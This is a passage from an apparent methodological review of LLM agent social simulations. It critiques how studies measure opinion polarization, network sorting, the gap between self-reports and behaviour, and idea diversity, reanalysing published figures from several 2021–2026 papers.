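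Bin Tareaf acknowledges that closure is partly mechanical when variance is very low, and finds that the personality mix predicts closure even after adjusting for variance. But variance is a poor substitute for s. A society split evenly between +1 and −1 has the same s as one split evenly between +3 and −3, but the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. A test that adjusts only for variance can therefore find an extra effect on closure even if all ties are random.

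Replies are better evidence of separation. In all five conditions, fewer replies crossed the divide than would be expected by chance. Under high Agreeableness, only 25 of about 600 replies crossed it, although 22% of pairs disagreed. Relative to chance, replies crossed the divide no more often in the varied society than in the baseline. There were few extra runs, so the smaller differences in the last column may be noise.

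Part of the shortfall comes from the feed. When Bin Tareaf removed the feed's preference for similar opinions, the baseline cross-cutting rate rose from 0.165 to 0.306, close to the share of opposing pairs. Under high Agreeableness the rate was still only 0.098, so agreeable agents avoid replying to opponents even when the feed doesn't hide them. Of the 36 differences between conditions and the baseline, 33 kept their sign after the change, which is good evidence that the feed did not create those differences.

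Chance baselines matter for other network measures too. In *Separating Polarization from Noise*, Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) tested eight scores, including the E–I index, on 203 Twitter networks. They compared each network with versions that kept every user's number of ties but shuffled who was tied to whom. One Finnish election network scored 0.68 on a popular measure, lower than the 0.74 average for its shuffled versions. Subtracting the shuffled score made all eight measures agree better with hand labels of which conversations were polarized, and this made more difference than the choice of measure. Their problem was worse than Bin Tareaf's in one respect, because they had no opinions to define the camps. They used an algorithm that looked for two groups in each network, and it found them even in random ones.

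A large score can remain well above chance after this check. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) simulated agents that chose their contacts partly by opinion, and a measure of community structure reached 0.763 on gun control. Shuffled networks scored 0.336, so about 44% of the original score came from the rule that gave every agent the same number of outgoing ties. The original score was still at least 18 standard deviations above chance.

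Sarle's coefficient has a different weakness. It equals 1 for any society with only two opinions, however uneven the split, as the last row of the table of invented societies shows. It rose by 0.12 under high Agreeableness, where one typical run ended with 98 agents on one side of gun control and 2 on the other. The rise probably reflects this uneven split rather than the formation of two camps. The coefficient is also undefined when all agents agree.

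### Agreeableness and Openness

Bin Tareaf also combined three average levels of Openness with three of Agreeableness. In Llama societies with low Agreeableness (0.2), raising Openness from 0.2 to 0.8 increased opinion variance from 0.53 to 1.38. In those with high Agreeableness (0.8), the same increase reduced variance from 0.97 to 0.44. Because the effect changes direction, no order-preserving rescaling of variance could remove this interaction.

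The conclusion that Openness reduces polarization among agreeable agents holds for variance but not for every measure. Compared with the baseline, the society high in both Openness and Agreeableness had a variance 0.84 lower, but its closure was 0.44 higher and its cross-cutting rate 0.125 lower, both of which indicate greater separation.

To compare models, Bin Tareaf fitted the nine group averages with the equation

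variance = a + b₁O + b₂A + b₃OA,

where O and A are the average levels of the two traits. The effect of Openness is then b₁ + b₃A. If b₃ is negative, the effect shrinks as Agreeableness rises, and it changes sign at A = −b₁/b₃.

| Model | b₃ | p | Agreeableness at which the effect of Openness changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.86 | 0.030 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −3.25 | 0.005 | 0.27 |
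| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.98 | 0.017 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.02 | 0.995 | none in range |

Results from three of the four models support the claim that Agreeableness changes the effect of Openness. It is less certain that the effect reverses sign. The reversal is clearest in Llama, but the interaction stayed significant in only three of the nine tests that each left out one group. In Qwen2.5-14B, the interaction stayed significant in all nine, but Openness increases variance only when Agreeableness is below 0.27, close to the lowest level tested, 0.2.

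The software's opinion question may also have enlarged the effect, because it included each agent's previous answer and the average leaning of posts the agent had seen. Bin Tareaf reran part of the grid without this information and reports that the crossover was larger. In the published group averages, however, the crossover has the same direction but appears smaller. Among disagreeable agents, raising Openness from 0.2 to 0.5 increased variance by 0.28 without the information and 0.53 with it. Among agreeable agents, raising Openness from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced variance by 0.14 without it and 0.36 with it.

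The comparison excludes two further models because their answers to a personality questionnaire did not follow the prompts well enough. Bin Tareaf added the rule that excluded one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, after seeing its results, and notes that the model's flat response would otherwise have counted against the interaction. The exclusion is still reasonable, because the full change in Openness moved that model's questionnaire score by only 0.35 points on a five-point scale, compared with 2.2 points for the main model.

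### Pineapple on pizza

Prompts for extreme personalities contain stronger language, which might lead agents to pick extreme answers to any question, even if their political opinions have not changed. To check for this, Bin Tareaf had the agents in every society also rate the statement "Pineapple belongs on pizza." If a personality mix only makes answers more emphatic, the pizza answers should spread out in the same runs where political answers become extreme.

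The two were unrelated in Llama (r = −0.06 over 258 runs) but positively correlated in Qwen2.5-14B (r = 0.37 over 129 runs). This helps explain why extremity did not replicate. Only four of the ten conditions that raised or lowered one trait changed extremity in the same direction in both models. Bin Tareaf concludes that extremity in Qwen2.5-14B partly reflects how emphatically agents use a rating scale, and does not treat the failed replication as evidence against the Llama result.

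This is a test of discriminant validity, since a measure of political polarization should not track opinions about pizza. It gives good reason to distrust extremity in Qwen2.5-14B, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement between the models. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation, and some personality mixes may really disagree more about pizza. The test also compares variance on one topic with extremity on others, as Bin Tareaf acknowledges. Using extremity for both would make the comparison more direct.

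### Polarization and group accuracy

TraitMix was meant to test whether less polarized groups are also less accurate. Agents privately estimated six quantities with known answers, such as Nepal's GDP, and Bin Tareaf compared the average estimate with the truth θ. An identity known as the diversity prediction theorem links the error of the average to the errors of the individuals:

(x̄ − θ)² = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − θ)² − (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

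The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates, which is the diversity term in the theorem. Suppose two agents estimate 8 and 14 and the truth is 10. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their average estimate is 11, and each agent is 3 away from it, so diversity is 3² = 9. The group's squared error is therefore 10 − 9 = 1. If both agents had estimated about 13.2, their average squared error would still be about 10, but diversity would be 0, so the group's squared error would also be about 10.

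Polarization measured as opinion variance can correlate with accuracy even if the agents never talk to each other. A wider mix of personalities may produce more varied opinions on gun control and, separately, more varied estimates of GDP. If the average individual error stays the same, the errors in the more varied estimates cancel better and the group becomes more accurate.

However, diversity does not guarantee accuracy. If the second agent's estimate rises from 14 to 20, diversity rises from 9 to 36, but the average individual error rises from 10 to 52 and the group's error from 1 to 16. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the identity guarantees only that the group's squared error never exceeds the average individual squared error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the identity provides little insight into the effect of diversity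 unless individual ability is held constant.

The raw correlations in TraitMix could support opposite conclusions about how polarization relates to accuracy. Over the 258 main Llama runs, accuracy correlated positively with opinion variance (0.27) and negatively with closure (−0.23) and extremity (−0.20). Its strongest correlation was with the cross-cutting rate (0.41). After Bin Tareaf adjusted for estimate diversity, average individual accuracy and the actual spread of personality traits, only the correlation with the cross-cutting rate remained significant, though it fell to 0.24. Bin Tareaf therefore kept that correlation as evidence and withdrew the other three.

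The remaining correlation is weak evidence that contact between opponents improves accuracy. The group's error is exactly the average individual error minus diversity, so a complete adjustment for both would leave no variation in the group's error to explain. Any correlation that remains must come from how the analysis scaled the quantities and averaged them over the six questions. A better test compares runs with the same personality mix, where the average correlation was 0.11 and not significant (p = 0.18).

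Two other measures of group performance were uninformative. One was the improvement in accuracy after discussion, which did not differ between conditions because agents hardly changed their private estimates. The other was accuracy on a task in which a group chose between two job candidates, with the facts that favoured the better one scattered among its members. Only about 12% of answers were correct under any condition, which left little room for differences. The study found no sign that reducing polarization makes groups less accurate, but it had only one informative measure of accuracy.

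### Changing what agents see

An experiment that changes agents' exposure to one another gives a clearer separation between measures. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, had 50 agents discuss a topic for 30 simulated days and rate their belief from −2 to +2. Each agent read opinions only from neighbours within two points of its own. The researchers used three measures: the variance of beliefs, the correlation between an agent's belief and its neighbours' average, and global disagreement. Global disagreement is

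DG = (1/2N) Σᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the average squared difference between agent i's belief and its neighbours' beliefs.

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this simulation in a framework that lets researchers swap one component at a time. The rebuilt simulation reproduced the original pattern on a scale-free network, where a few agents have many more ties than the rest. Variance rose by 0.59 (0.58 in the original), neighbour correlation by 0.58 (0.67), and disagreement fell by 0.36 (0.47).

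Next they changed only whose opinions the agents read. When agents read opposing opinions instead of similar ones, final variance fell from 2.72 to 1.80 and disagreement from 2.23 to 1.56. Neighbour correlation rose slightly, from 0.38 with similar opinions to 0.41 with opposing ones, and was 0.45 with a random selection. With five runs per condition, these increases could easily be noise, but there is no sign that reading opposing opinions broke up the like-minded neighbourhoods.

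Much of the disagreement between the three measures disappears when they are put on the same scale. If neighbours are no more alike than strangers, the expected value of DG is roughly the variance, so DG falls whenever opinions move closer together. Dividing DG by the variance gives 0.82 with similar opinions and 0.87 with opposing ones. Neighbours therefore disagreed about as much in both cases relative to the overall spread, which matches the correlation. Exposure to opposing opinions changed the spread of opinion but had little effect on how opinions were sorted among neighbours.

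The same calculation works for later experiments in which Sarangi and colleagues varied the language model, the agents' memory and whether agents saw their previous answer. Disagreement divided by variance ranks the eight combinations almost the same way as neighbour correlation does (an absolute rank correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.83 for raw disagreement). The three measures therefore mainly measure two things, spread and sorting.

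This also casts doubt on the original study's conclusion that random networks resist echo chambers. Wang and colleagues based it on disagreement, which rose by 0.16 on the random network and fell on the other two types. But variance rose more on the random network than on either of the others, and neighbour correlation rose more there than on the small-world network, which has tight clusters joined by short paths. If beliefs began evenly spread over the five whole numbers from −2 to +2 and were assigned to agents at random, disagreement relative to variance would have ended at about 0.74 on the random network and 0.70 on the small-world one. In the reproduction, disagreement rose slightly on both.

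### One construct or several?

In the Llama runs of TraitMix, variance and closure correlated at −0.76. If all these measures captured the same construct imperfectly, they should tend to rise and fall together. Random error can weaken a positive correlation, but it would not produce a strong negative one.

Someone who thinks polarization is a single construct could reply that some of the measures are bad. If polarization means division into opposed camps, a unanimous society is not polarized, and neither closure nor extremity is an adequate measure on its own. This is a strong objection to using TraitMix as proof that polarization has several parts, because the negative correlation arises largely because closure is high in one-sided societies. The objection does not explain the exposure experiment, where variance fell by a third but sorting stayed about the same, whether measured by a correlation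 or by a chance-adjusted measure.

Research on human opinion also favours measuring polarization in several ways. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, traces the distinction between dispersion and bimodality to political science in the 1990s, and notes that the two measures agree at full consensus and maximal division but can differ in between. *SimPol* (2026) cites nine ways to define polarization on a single opinion scale and recommends treating them as complementary. Using survey data from 141 countries, *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) finds that the countries that look polarized by the spread of opinion are generally not those that look polarized by bimodality or by how closely positions on different issues line up.

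Simulation studies use "polarization" inconsistently. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026) uses the word only for variance and calls average distance from neutral "extremization". *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) has one index for division across the whole society and another for sameness within an agent's neighbourhood. It treats these as different properties and tracks which changes first.

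Measures of distinct properties can still agree. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had groups of ten agents debate subsidies for electric cars and choose whom to listen to. They measured the final spread of opinion and a homophily index, which is how much further an agent's opinion was from those of the peers it ignored than from those of the peers it heard. The two measures ranked six language models almost identically, with GPT-4.1 highest on both. Some of this agreement is mechanical, because the index cannot be large when all opinions are close together. But dividing the index by the final spread leaves the top three models in the same order, so agents also listened more selectively under the models that preserved more disagreement.

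The exposure experiment shows that spread and sorting are not interchangeable, though a researcher who had compared only those six models might reasonably have treated them as if they were. A platform that showed its users more opposing views could reduce the spread of opinion while leaving like-minded neighbourhoods in place.

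## What agents say and what they do

Some measures of polarization come from what agents say and others from what they do. Bin Tareaf calculated opinion variance from agents' private ratings and the cross-cutting rate from their replies to each other. If two such measures give conflicting results, one of them may be faulty, or the agents' behavior may really differ from their attitudes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to question and observe the same agents.

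In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built each political agent from a respondent to the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a large survey of US voters. They gave each agent a questionnaire about the two main parties, then placed the agents on a simulated Twitter and recorded whom they followed.

### Removing partisan statements

Every prompt for an agent includes its persona, a short description addressed to "you". One persona describes a 32-year-old data analyst from California who voted for Joe Biden and is a strong Democrat. She loves scientists, hates Donald Trump, considers herself slightly liberal and likes wine tasting. Michailidis and colleagues removed the partisan statements in three steps, each keeping the earlier removals:

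1. the lists of people and groups the agent loves or hates
2. the statement of party identity
3. the statement of how the agent voted in 2020

Even after the third step, the persona still gives the agent's ideology and the national problems it considers most important.

The questionnaire yields three measures:

- The thermometer gap is T_in − T_out, where T_in is how warmly an agent feels towards its own party, from 0 to 100, and T_out is how warmly it feels towards the other.
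- The trait gap is the share of traits an agent attributes to its own party minus the share it attributes to the other. The researchers calculated it separately for good traits (intelligent, honest, generous) and bad ones (hypocritical, selfish, mean).
- The follow gap is the share of agents that would follow a member of their own party minus the share that would follow an opponent.

The model answers each question separately, without seeing its other answers, so agents cannot make their answers consistent by copying them.

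In the simulation, 500 agents interacted for 5,000 steps, with ten random seeds per setting. The gpt-5.4-mini runs used 200 agents and 2,000 steps because the model was expensive. At each step, an agent read ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. It saw the post author's short public biography only after reposting, and then decided whether to follow the author. The results below are for gpt-4o-mini with a feed that favours posts from the opposing party. Michailidis and colleagues report the same patterns for three other models and for a chronological feed.

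| Statements removed | Thermometer gap | Trait and follow gaps | Ties between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points above the survey | at or near the maximum | virtually none |
| Love/hate lists | equal to the survey | unchanged | unchanged |
| Lists and party | below the survey | smaller | largest increase |
| Lists, party and vote | further below | smaller; 46.0% of Democratic and 22.4% of Republican agents would follow an opponent | further increase |

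Some of the questionnaire results matched the behavioural ones. Answers to the trait and follow questions changed at the same step as the ties did, and only the thermometer scores changed when the love/hate lists were removed. Answers to the follow question predicted the agents' behaviour, which someone who distrusted all questionnaires would have missed.

The researchers compiled the lists from the survey's own thermometer answers, writing "You love" for a rating of at least 90 and "You hate" for one of 10 or less. A model that is told "You love Democrats" and then rates Democrats above 90 may only be repeating its prompt, which would explain the thermometer's response.

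The other measures may also have been too coarse to show a change at the first step. Follow questions have yes-or-no answers, and trait questions add only a "don't know" option, which the trait gap ignores. With the full persona, all Democratic agents called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and an agent could become less hostile and still give the same answers. Ties between parties started near zero, so a small change might not have been visible there either. Thresholds caused the same problem when they made language models' abilities seem to appear suddenly.

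The order of the removals also matters. Michailidis and colleagues removed the lists of enemies before they removed party identity. The follow gap shrank only when they removed party identity, so they conclude that party identity drives the gap. But if either a party label or a list of enemies is enough to keep an agent partisan, whichever the researchers remove second will seem to be the cause. The stepwise results therefore support a claim about removing both.

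Removing the same statements only from the public biographies had little effect on the network. Agents don't see a biography until they have chosen a post, so much of the political sorting may have happened by then.

### The comparison with real networks

Michailidis and colleagues compared the agents with two real networks. One comes from Halberstam and Knight's *Homophily, Group Size, and the Diffusion of Political Information in Social Networks*, which covers 2.2 million politically engaged Twitter users during the 2012 US elections. Michailidis and colleagues cite it as showing that 33% of liberal users follow conservatives and 20% of conservative users follow liberals. In the other network, of about 4,000 US legislators, 21.5% of ties crossed party lines. The researchers acknowledge that neither group represents ordinary users.

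No condition matched every benchmark. Removing the love/hate lists brought the thermometer gap to the survey value but left the parties almost completely separate. Removing party identity as well brought Republican agents close to the real rate of cross-party following. Democratic agents came close only after the third removal, when the thermometer gap was already too small. A researcher who chose a persona by the thermometer gap alone would therefore get an unrealistically divided network, while using only network ties would lead to agents that are too fond of their opponents. *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, an earlier workshop paper (Michailidis and Santos, 2026), had only network measures and so could not reveal this conflict.

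The benchmarks also differ in whether they count users or ties. If every user follows ten accounts and one of them belongs to an opponent, 100% of users follow across party lines but only 10% of ties cross them. The questionnaire's 46.0% and 22.4% are instead the shares of agents who said they were willing to follow an opponent. Stated willingness need not equal an observed rate even in a perfect simulation, so the similarity between the 22.4% for Republican agents and the 20% for real conservatives does not by itself show that the simulation is accurate.

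An agent that is willing to follow an opponent forms a tie only if it first reposts that opponent. Suppose agents would follow 46% of the opponents they repost and 90% of the members of their own party they repost. If half of their reposts come from opponents, the share of new ties that cross party lines is 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.45), or 34%. If only a tenth of their reposts come from opponents, the share is 0.046 / (0.046 + 0.81), or about 5%. The agents' answers about whom they would follow could be accurate in both cases.

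This also affects the difference between the parties. After party identity was removed, Republican agents were more reluctant than Democratic ones to follow opponents. Michailidis and colleagues note that this resembles observational data but contradicts a Twitter field experiment in which both parties preferred their own side equally. The experiment is the better comparison for the follow question, since both measure willingness to follow when given the opportunity. Observed ties also depend on how many opponents are available, because members of the smaller party would follow across party lines more often even if they chose at random.

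The paper describes the network as moving towards "almost full integration", which seems too strong. The E–I index used in the study equals 2c − 1, where c is the share of ties that cross party lines, so the legislators' 21.5% corresponds to −0.57. With two parties of equal size, random ties would give about 0, so a simulated network that matched the legislators would still be strongly divided.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that agents are too partisan because a survey records a position on every issue but not how much the respondent cares, and a persona turns each position into a standing instruction. To test whether other interests would make agents less partisan, they told half the agents that they love soccer and half that they hate it. Political polarization did not change. Division over soccer grew as they removed political statements, which fits their explanation, but it soon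 levelled off. Adding one sentence about soccer is a weak test of whether a fuller personality would reduce partisanship.

### Self-descriptions across 25 models

Questions about broader traits have predicted behavior less well than the follow question. Most earlier tests used human personality questionnaires, so they might have failed because human traits describe language models badly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits with high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93).

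Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them for the same five traits, and three LLM judges rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across models, with the reliability of the human ratings in the last column.

| Trait | Self-report and humans | Self-report and LLM judges | Humans and LLM judges | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
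| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

Self-report correlated with human ratings at 0.09 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain this, because a measure with a reliability of 0.62 can still correlate at up to √0.62, or about 0.79, with a perfect measure of the same thing, and the correlation for guardedness was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, but its interval includes zero, and models that described themselves as wordy had only a weak tendency to write more words (r = 0.12). With only 25 models, a moderate correlation for any one trait remains possible.

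For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models, which shows how a shared method can make self-reports appear valid. The difference is significant in a single uncorrected test (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. It persisted after adjusting for length and formatting, so the judges were not simply rewarding long or tidy replies.

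Personas can widen the gap between self-report and behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted models to be agreeable, and self-reported agreeableness rose sharply (regression coefficient 3.95). The same prompts had almost no effect on sycophancy (0.03), measured by whether a model abandoned its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Partisan personas, by contrast, strongly affected whom agents followed. One likely reason is that "You are a strong Democrat" is directly relevant to whether to follow a Republican, whereas "be agreeable" does not determine how to answer a moral dilemma.

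### Two questionnaires and one model

Agents' questionnaire results often agree with one another much better than with the agents' behaviour. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) gave 310 GPT-4 agents short biographies and had them rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives. They extracted ten personality dimensions from the ratings and compared the six closest to HEXACO, a standard personality model, with the agents' scores on a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.765 in absolute value, ranging from 0.447 for openness to 0.934 for conscientiousness.

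This is close to what Campbell and Fiske called reliability, because GPT-4 described the same character from the same biography both times. Mercer and colleagues recognised the problem and had other models answer the questionnaire for the same agents. Agreement with GPT-4's adjective ratings stayed high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.751) and Phi-4 (0.712) but fell to 0.217 for the small Llama 3.2.

The agreement with Claude is good evidence that the scores do not depend only on a quirk of GPT-4. The Phi-4 result adds less, because Phi-4 was distilled from GPT-4. All four models also read biographies that GPT-4 wrote. If a biography calls someone meticulous, several models will naturally rate that character as conscientious. The study shows that capable models find similar traits in the same text, which is useful for checking a persona. It does not test whether an agent would carry out a task conscientiously.

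### Arguments and opinions

Agents' language can also be more alike than their stated opinions. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, had 50 Llama 3.2 agents discuss four policy topics for ten rounds. Up to ten agents always held the most favourable opinion, +2 on a scale from −2 to +2. The rest started between −1 and +1 and could move one point per round. The researchers measured how closely the flexible agents' written reasons in the last round resembled those of the fixed agents, using cosine similarity between numerical representations of the texts.

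They conclude that language converges faster and more completely than opinion, so someone reading only the arguments would overestimate how much the agents agree. But cosine similarity and opinion points have no common scale, so "more completely" has no definite meaning. Some of the opinion changes were also large. The flexible agents started near 0 on average, so fully adopting the fixed opinion would mean a shift of about 2 points. With four fixed agents, the average shift was 0.68 on AI regulation, 1.05 on climate, 1.51 on immigration and 1.55 on vaccine mandates.

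Comparing topics gives better evidence, because it depends only on the order of the scores. With ten fixed agents, the arguments were most similar on AI regulation, where opinions moved least (1.49), and least similar on climate, where opinions moved most (1.92), so text similarity was not just a proxy for agreement. However, arguments about AI regulation may use similar vocabulary whichever side they take. Comparing arguments from separate discussions of the same topic would show how much similarity to expect when agents don't influence each other.

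The baseline that Berjawi and colleagues report does not solve this. It comes from discussions with no fixed agents, where their formula has no texts to compare with, so they must have calculated it differently. They also acknowledge that measuring only the last round cannot show whether language changed before opinion. A rise in similarity also does not show who imitated whom, because the fixed agents kept their opinion but rewrote their reasons every round after reading everyone else's.

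### When disagreement discredits a measure

A questionnaire about conduct should predict that conduct. Contreras's guardedness items ask models whether they tend to refuse ambiguous requests. People and LLM judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' self-reports predicted neither group's ratings, so self-report is a poor measure of guarded behaviour. The evidence on deference is weaker because human and LLM ratings correlated at only 0.25. Self-reports did not predict those ratings either, but the ratings may be a poor measure of behaviour.

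The thermometer questions are about feelings. A person can dislike a party and still follow its politicians for the news, so a mismatch between feelings and ties does not discredit either measure. But an agent's "feelings" should count as a separate construct only if its thermometer answers predict something besides the persona statements behind them. Michailidis and colleagues could test this with the comments that agents write when they share headlines. If the answers predicted the tone of those comments but not the ties, attitude and conduct would be distinct. If they predicted neither, the answers would probably just reflect the prompt.

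Some evidence supports the use of self-report. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026), which reviews earlier work, notes that some studies found personality measures of language models reliable and valid with suitable prompts, although others found that models' behaviour diverged from human patterns. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, surveyed agents about topics such as taxes and then paired them for conversation. With Gemma-3-12B, agreement fell from 3.76 on a five-point scale for pairs with identical preferences to 1.90 for pairs at opposite extremes. The relationship between preference gap and agreement was significant in five of the nine models tested.

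Finer predictions mostly failed. Pairs who shared a strong dislike scored 2.6 for agreement, compared with 4.8 for pairs who shared a strong liking. Mooney and colleagues attribute this to incoherent agents, but the LLM judge that scored the conversations may have confused criticism of the topic with disagreement between the speakers. Human ratings of the same conversations could settle which explanation is right. Among pairs with opposite preferences, the agents who described themselves as *least* open to persuasion agreed the most, a failure that is harder to attribute to the judge.

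Tests of behaviour also have limits. Contreras used only 20 user prompts and acknowledges that models may answer rating scales differently from open-ended questions. Han and colleagues counted a link between a trait and a task as correct if it had the same direction as in people, but a model's self-reports could predict its behaviour in a different pattern. About 24% of the links they tested were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but only 52% of those had the human direction. For one model, Qwen3 235B, 82% of its links did.

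Observing agents' choices is often more informative than asking about them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions substantially better than stated preferences. Some of this advantage is expected, because choices are being used to predict other choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) adds that a hypothetical scenario tests revealed preferences only if the model plausibly takes it for an actual choice. By that standard, answers to the follow question are still self-report, even though they changed in step with the ties.

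Questionnaires can also show whether agents were polarized before they interacted, which observing the finished network cannot. Michailidis and colleagues surveyed their agents before any interaction and found them already polarized. A researcher who saw only the divided network might have attributed the division to the feed or to the agents' influence on one another.

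## Whether agents become more alike

To show that interaction made agents more alike or polarized them, a researcher has to know how they differed beforehand. The researcher also needs a measure of similarity, and the choice matters because two texts can share a meaning without sharing words. Studies of whether agents become more alike have mostly looked at teams of agents that generate ideas and at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026.

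### Measuring variety in texts

Lexical overlap is the share of words or phrases that texts have in common. "The committee rejected the plan" and "The panel turned down the proposal" mean the same thing, but they share only "the" out of eight different words, so their overlap is one eighth.

Other measures use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Mean embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of texts.

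The Vendi score estimates how many different texts a set effectively contains. It starts from an n-by-n table K of the similarities between n texts. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

If all n texts are identical, every entry of K is 1. K/n then has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If the texts are completely dissimilar, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so every eigenvalue of K/n is 1/n and the score is n.

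Suppose an embedding model gives the two committee sentences a similarity of 0.9. Their distance is then 0.1 and their Vendi score is 1.22, close to the score of 1 for a single text. Agents that paraphrase each other therefore look varied when measured by lexical overlap and nearly uniform when measured by the Vendi score.

The two embedding measures can also disagree. If two unrelated ideas are each written twice, the four texts have a mean distance of 0.67 and a Vendi score of 2. Four different ideas with a similarity of one third between every pair have the same mean distance but a Vendi score of 3.5.

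Unlike mean distance, the Vendi score depends on how many texts there are. If every pair of texts has a similarity of 0.8, the mean distance is 0.2 for any number of texts, but the Vendi score is 3.0 for 25 texts and 3.5 for 50. Comparisons of Vendi scores therefore need sets of equal size.

### Teams that write research proposals

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had small teams of agents discuss a machine-learning topic and write a research proposal. Most teams had three agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3. Each type of team wrote 1,000 proposals, from 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics. The researchers conclude that interaction, and hierarchy in particular, reduces the diversity of ideas.

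The table compares five types of team. The first three columns of scores are calculated from the proposals for all topics pooled together. The lexical score is the weighted share of three-word phrases that are distinct, so a higher value means less repetition. The last column is the average of the Vendi scores calculated separately for each of the 20 topics.

| Team | Vendi, pooled | Mean distance, pooled | Lexical, pooled | Vendi, within topics |
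|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers, no leader | 8.08 | 0.311 | 0.788 | 2.76 |
| Leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 0.296 | 0.780 | 2.29 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 0.272 | 0.781 | 2.53 |
| Senior researchers, no set roles | 5.57 | 0.285 | 0.638 | 3.09 or 1.66 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 0.225 | 0.734 | 2.20 |

Junior teams produced more varied proposals than interdisciplinary ones on every measure, and the result held with a second embedding model. Junior teams' proposal titles also used a wider vocabulary, with 958 different words out of 6,146, compared with 729 out of 10,411 for interdisciplinary teams.

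The effect of having a leader is less certain. When scores were pooled across topics, teams with a leader were more diverse than senior researchers without set roles, by both Vendi score and mean distance. Within topics, they were less diverse by both measures (Vendi score 2.29 against 3.09, mean distance 0.130 against 0.185). The within-topic gap had the same direction at three settings of the model's randomness. The reversal therefore comes from pooling the topics, not from the choice of measure.

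In a pool of 1,000 proposals with 50 per topic, 95% of all pairs come from different topics, so pooled mean distance mostly measures how far apart the proposals for different topics are. Teams with a leader may have kept closer to their assigned topic, which would make their proposals more alike within topics and more different across topics. The within-topic score is the better measure of whether teams keep having the same idea.

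The paper gives two within-topic scores for the teams without roles. Several tables list about 3.09, but a comparison with mixed-model teams implies 1.66, which would remove the reversal. The lower score is probably a labelling error, because it matches the paper's score for teams running on GPT-5.1. If 3.09 is correct, the teams without roles were also more diverse within topics than the junior teams, which had the highest pooled scores.

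### Checking the metrics against experts

Five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of proposal sets from different types of team and chose the more diverse set in each pair. The Vendi score agreed with the majority's choice in 87% of cases, "structural disorder" in 82% and mean distance in 81%, compared with about half for guessing. This test did not include the lexical score.

Structural disorder is 1 − φ, where φ is the average cosine similarity between each text and the average of all the texts. For vectors of length 1, which is the usual format, and a mean distance of D,

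φ² = 1 − D(n − 1)/n.

This reproduces the published values. For junior teams, D = 0.311 gives φ = 0.83 and a disorder of 0.17. Structural disorder and mean distance must therefore rank sets of the same size identically. Their agreement is not independent support, so the study effectively validated two distinct measures. With about 100 comparisons per student, the gap between 87% and 81% is too small to establish that the Vendi score is better.

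The students compared proposals on the same topic, so their judgments support the within-topic scores more directly than the pooled ones. The judgments also support using embeddings for research proposals in general, since 81% is well above chance.

### Team size and blind writing

The claim that larger teams waste agents depends on dividing the within-topic Vendi score by the number of agents. Chen and colleagues calculated this ratio, which fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. But the score itself rose from 3.09 to 3.32, and it rose on 17 of the 20 topics.

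Comparing this score with the number of agents is misleading, because each team writes one proposal per session and the maximum for 50 sessions is therefore 50, whatever the team size. Even if adding agents had no effect, the ratio would have fallen to 0.44. Larger teams produced slightly more varied proposals, but nothing in the data suggests that the score should grow in proportion to team size.

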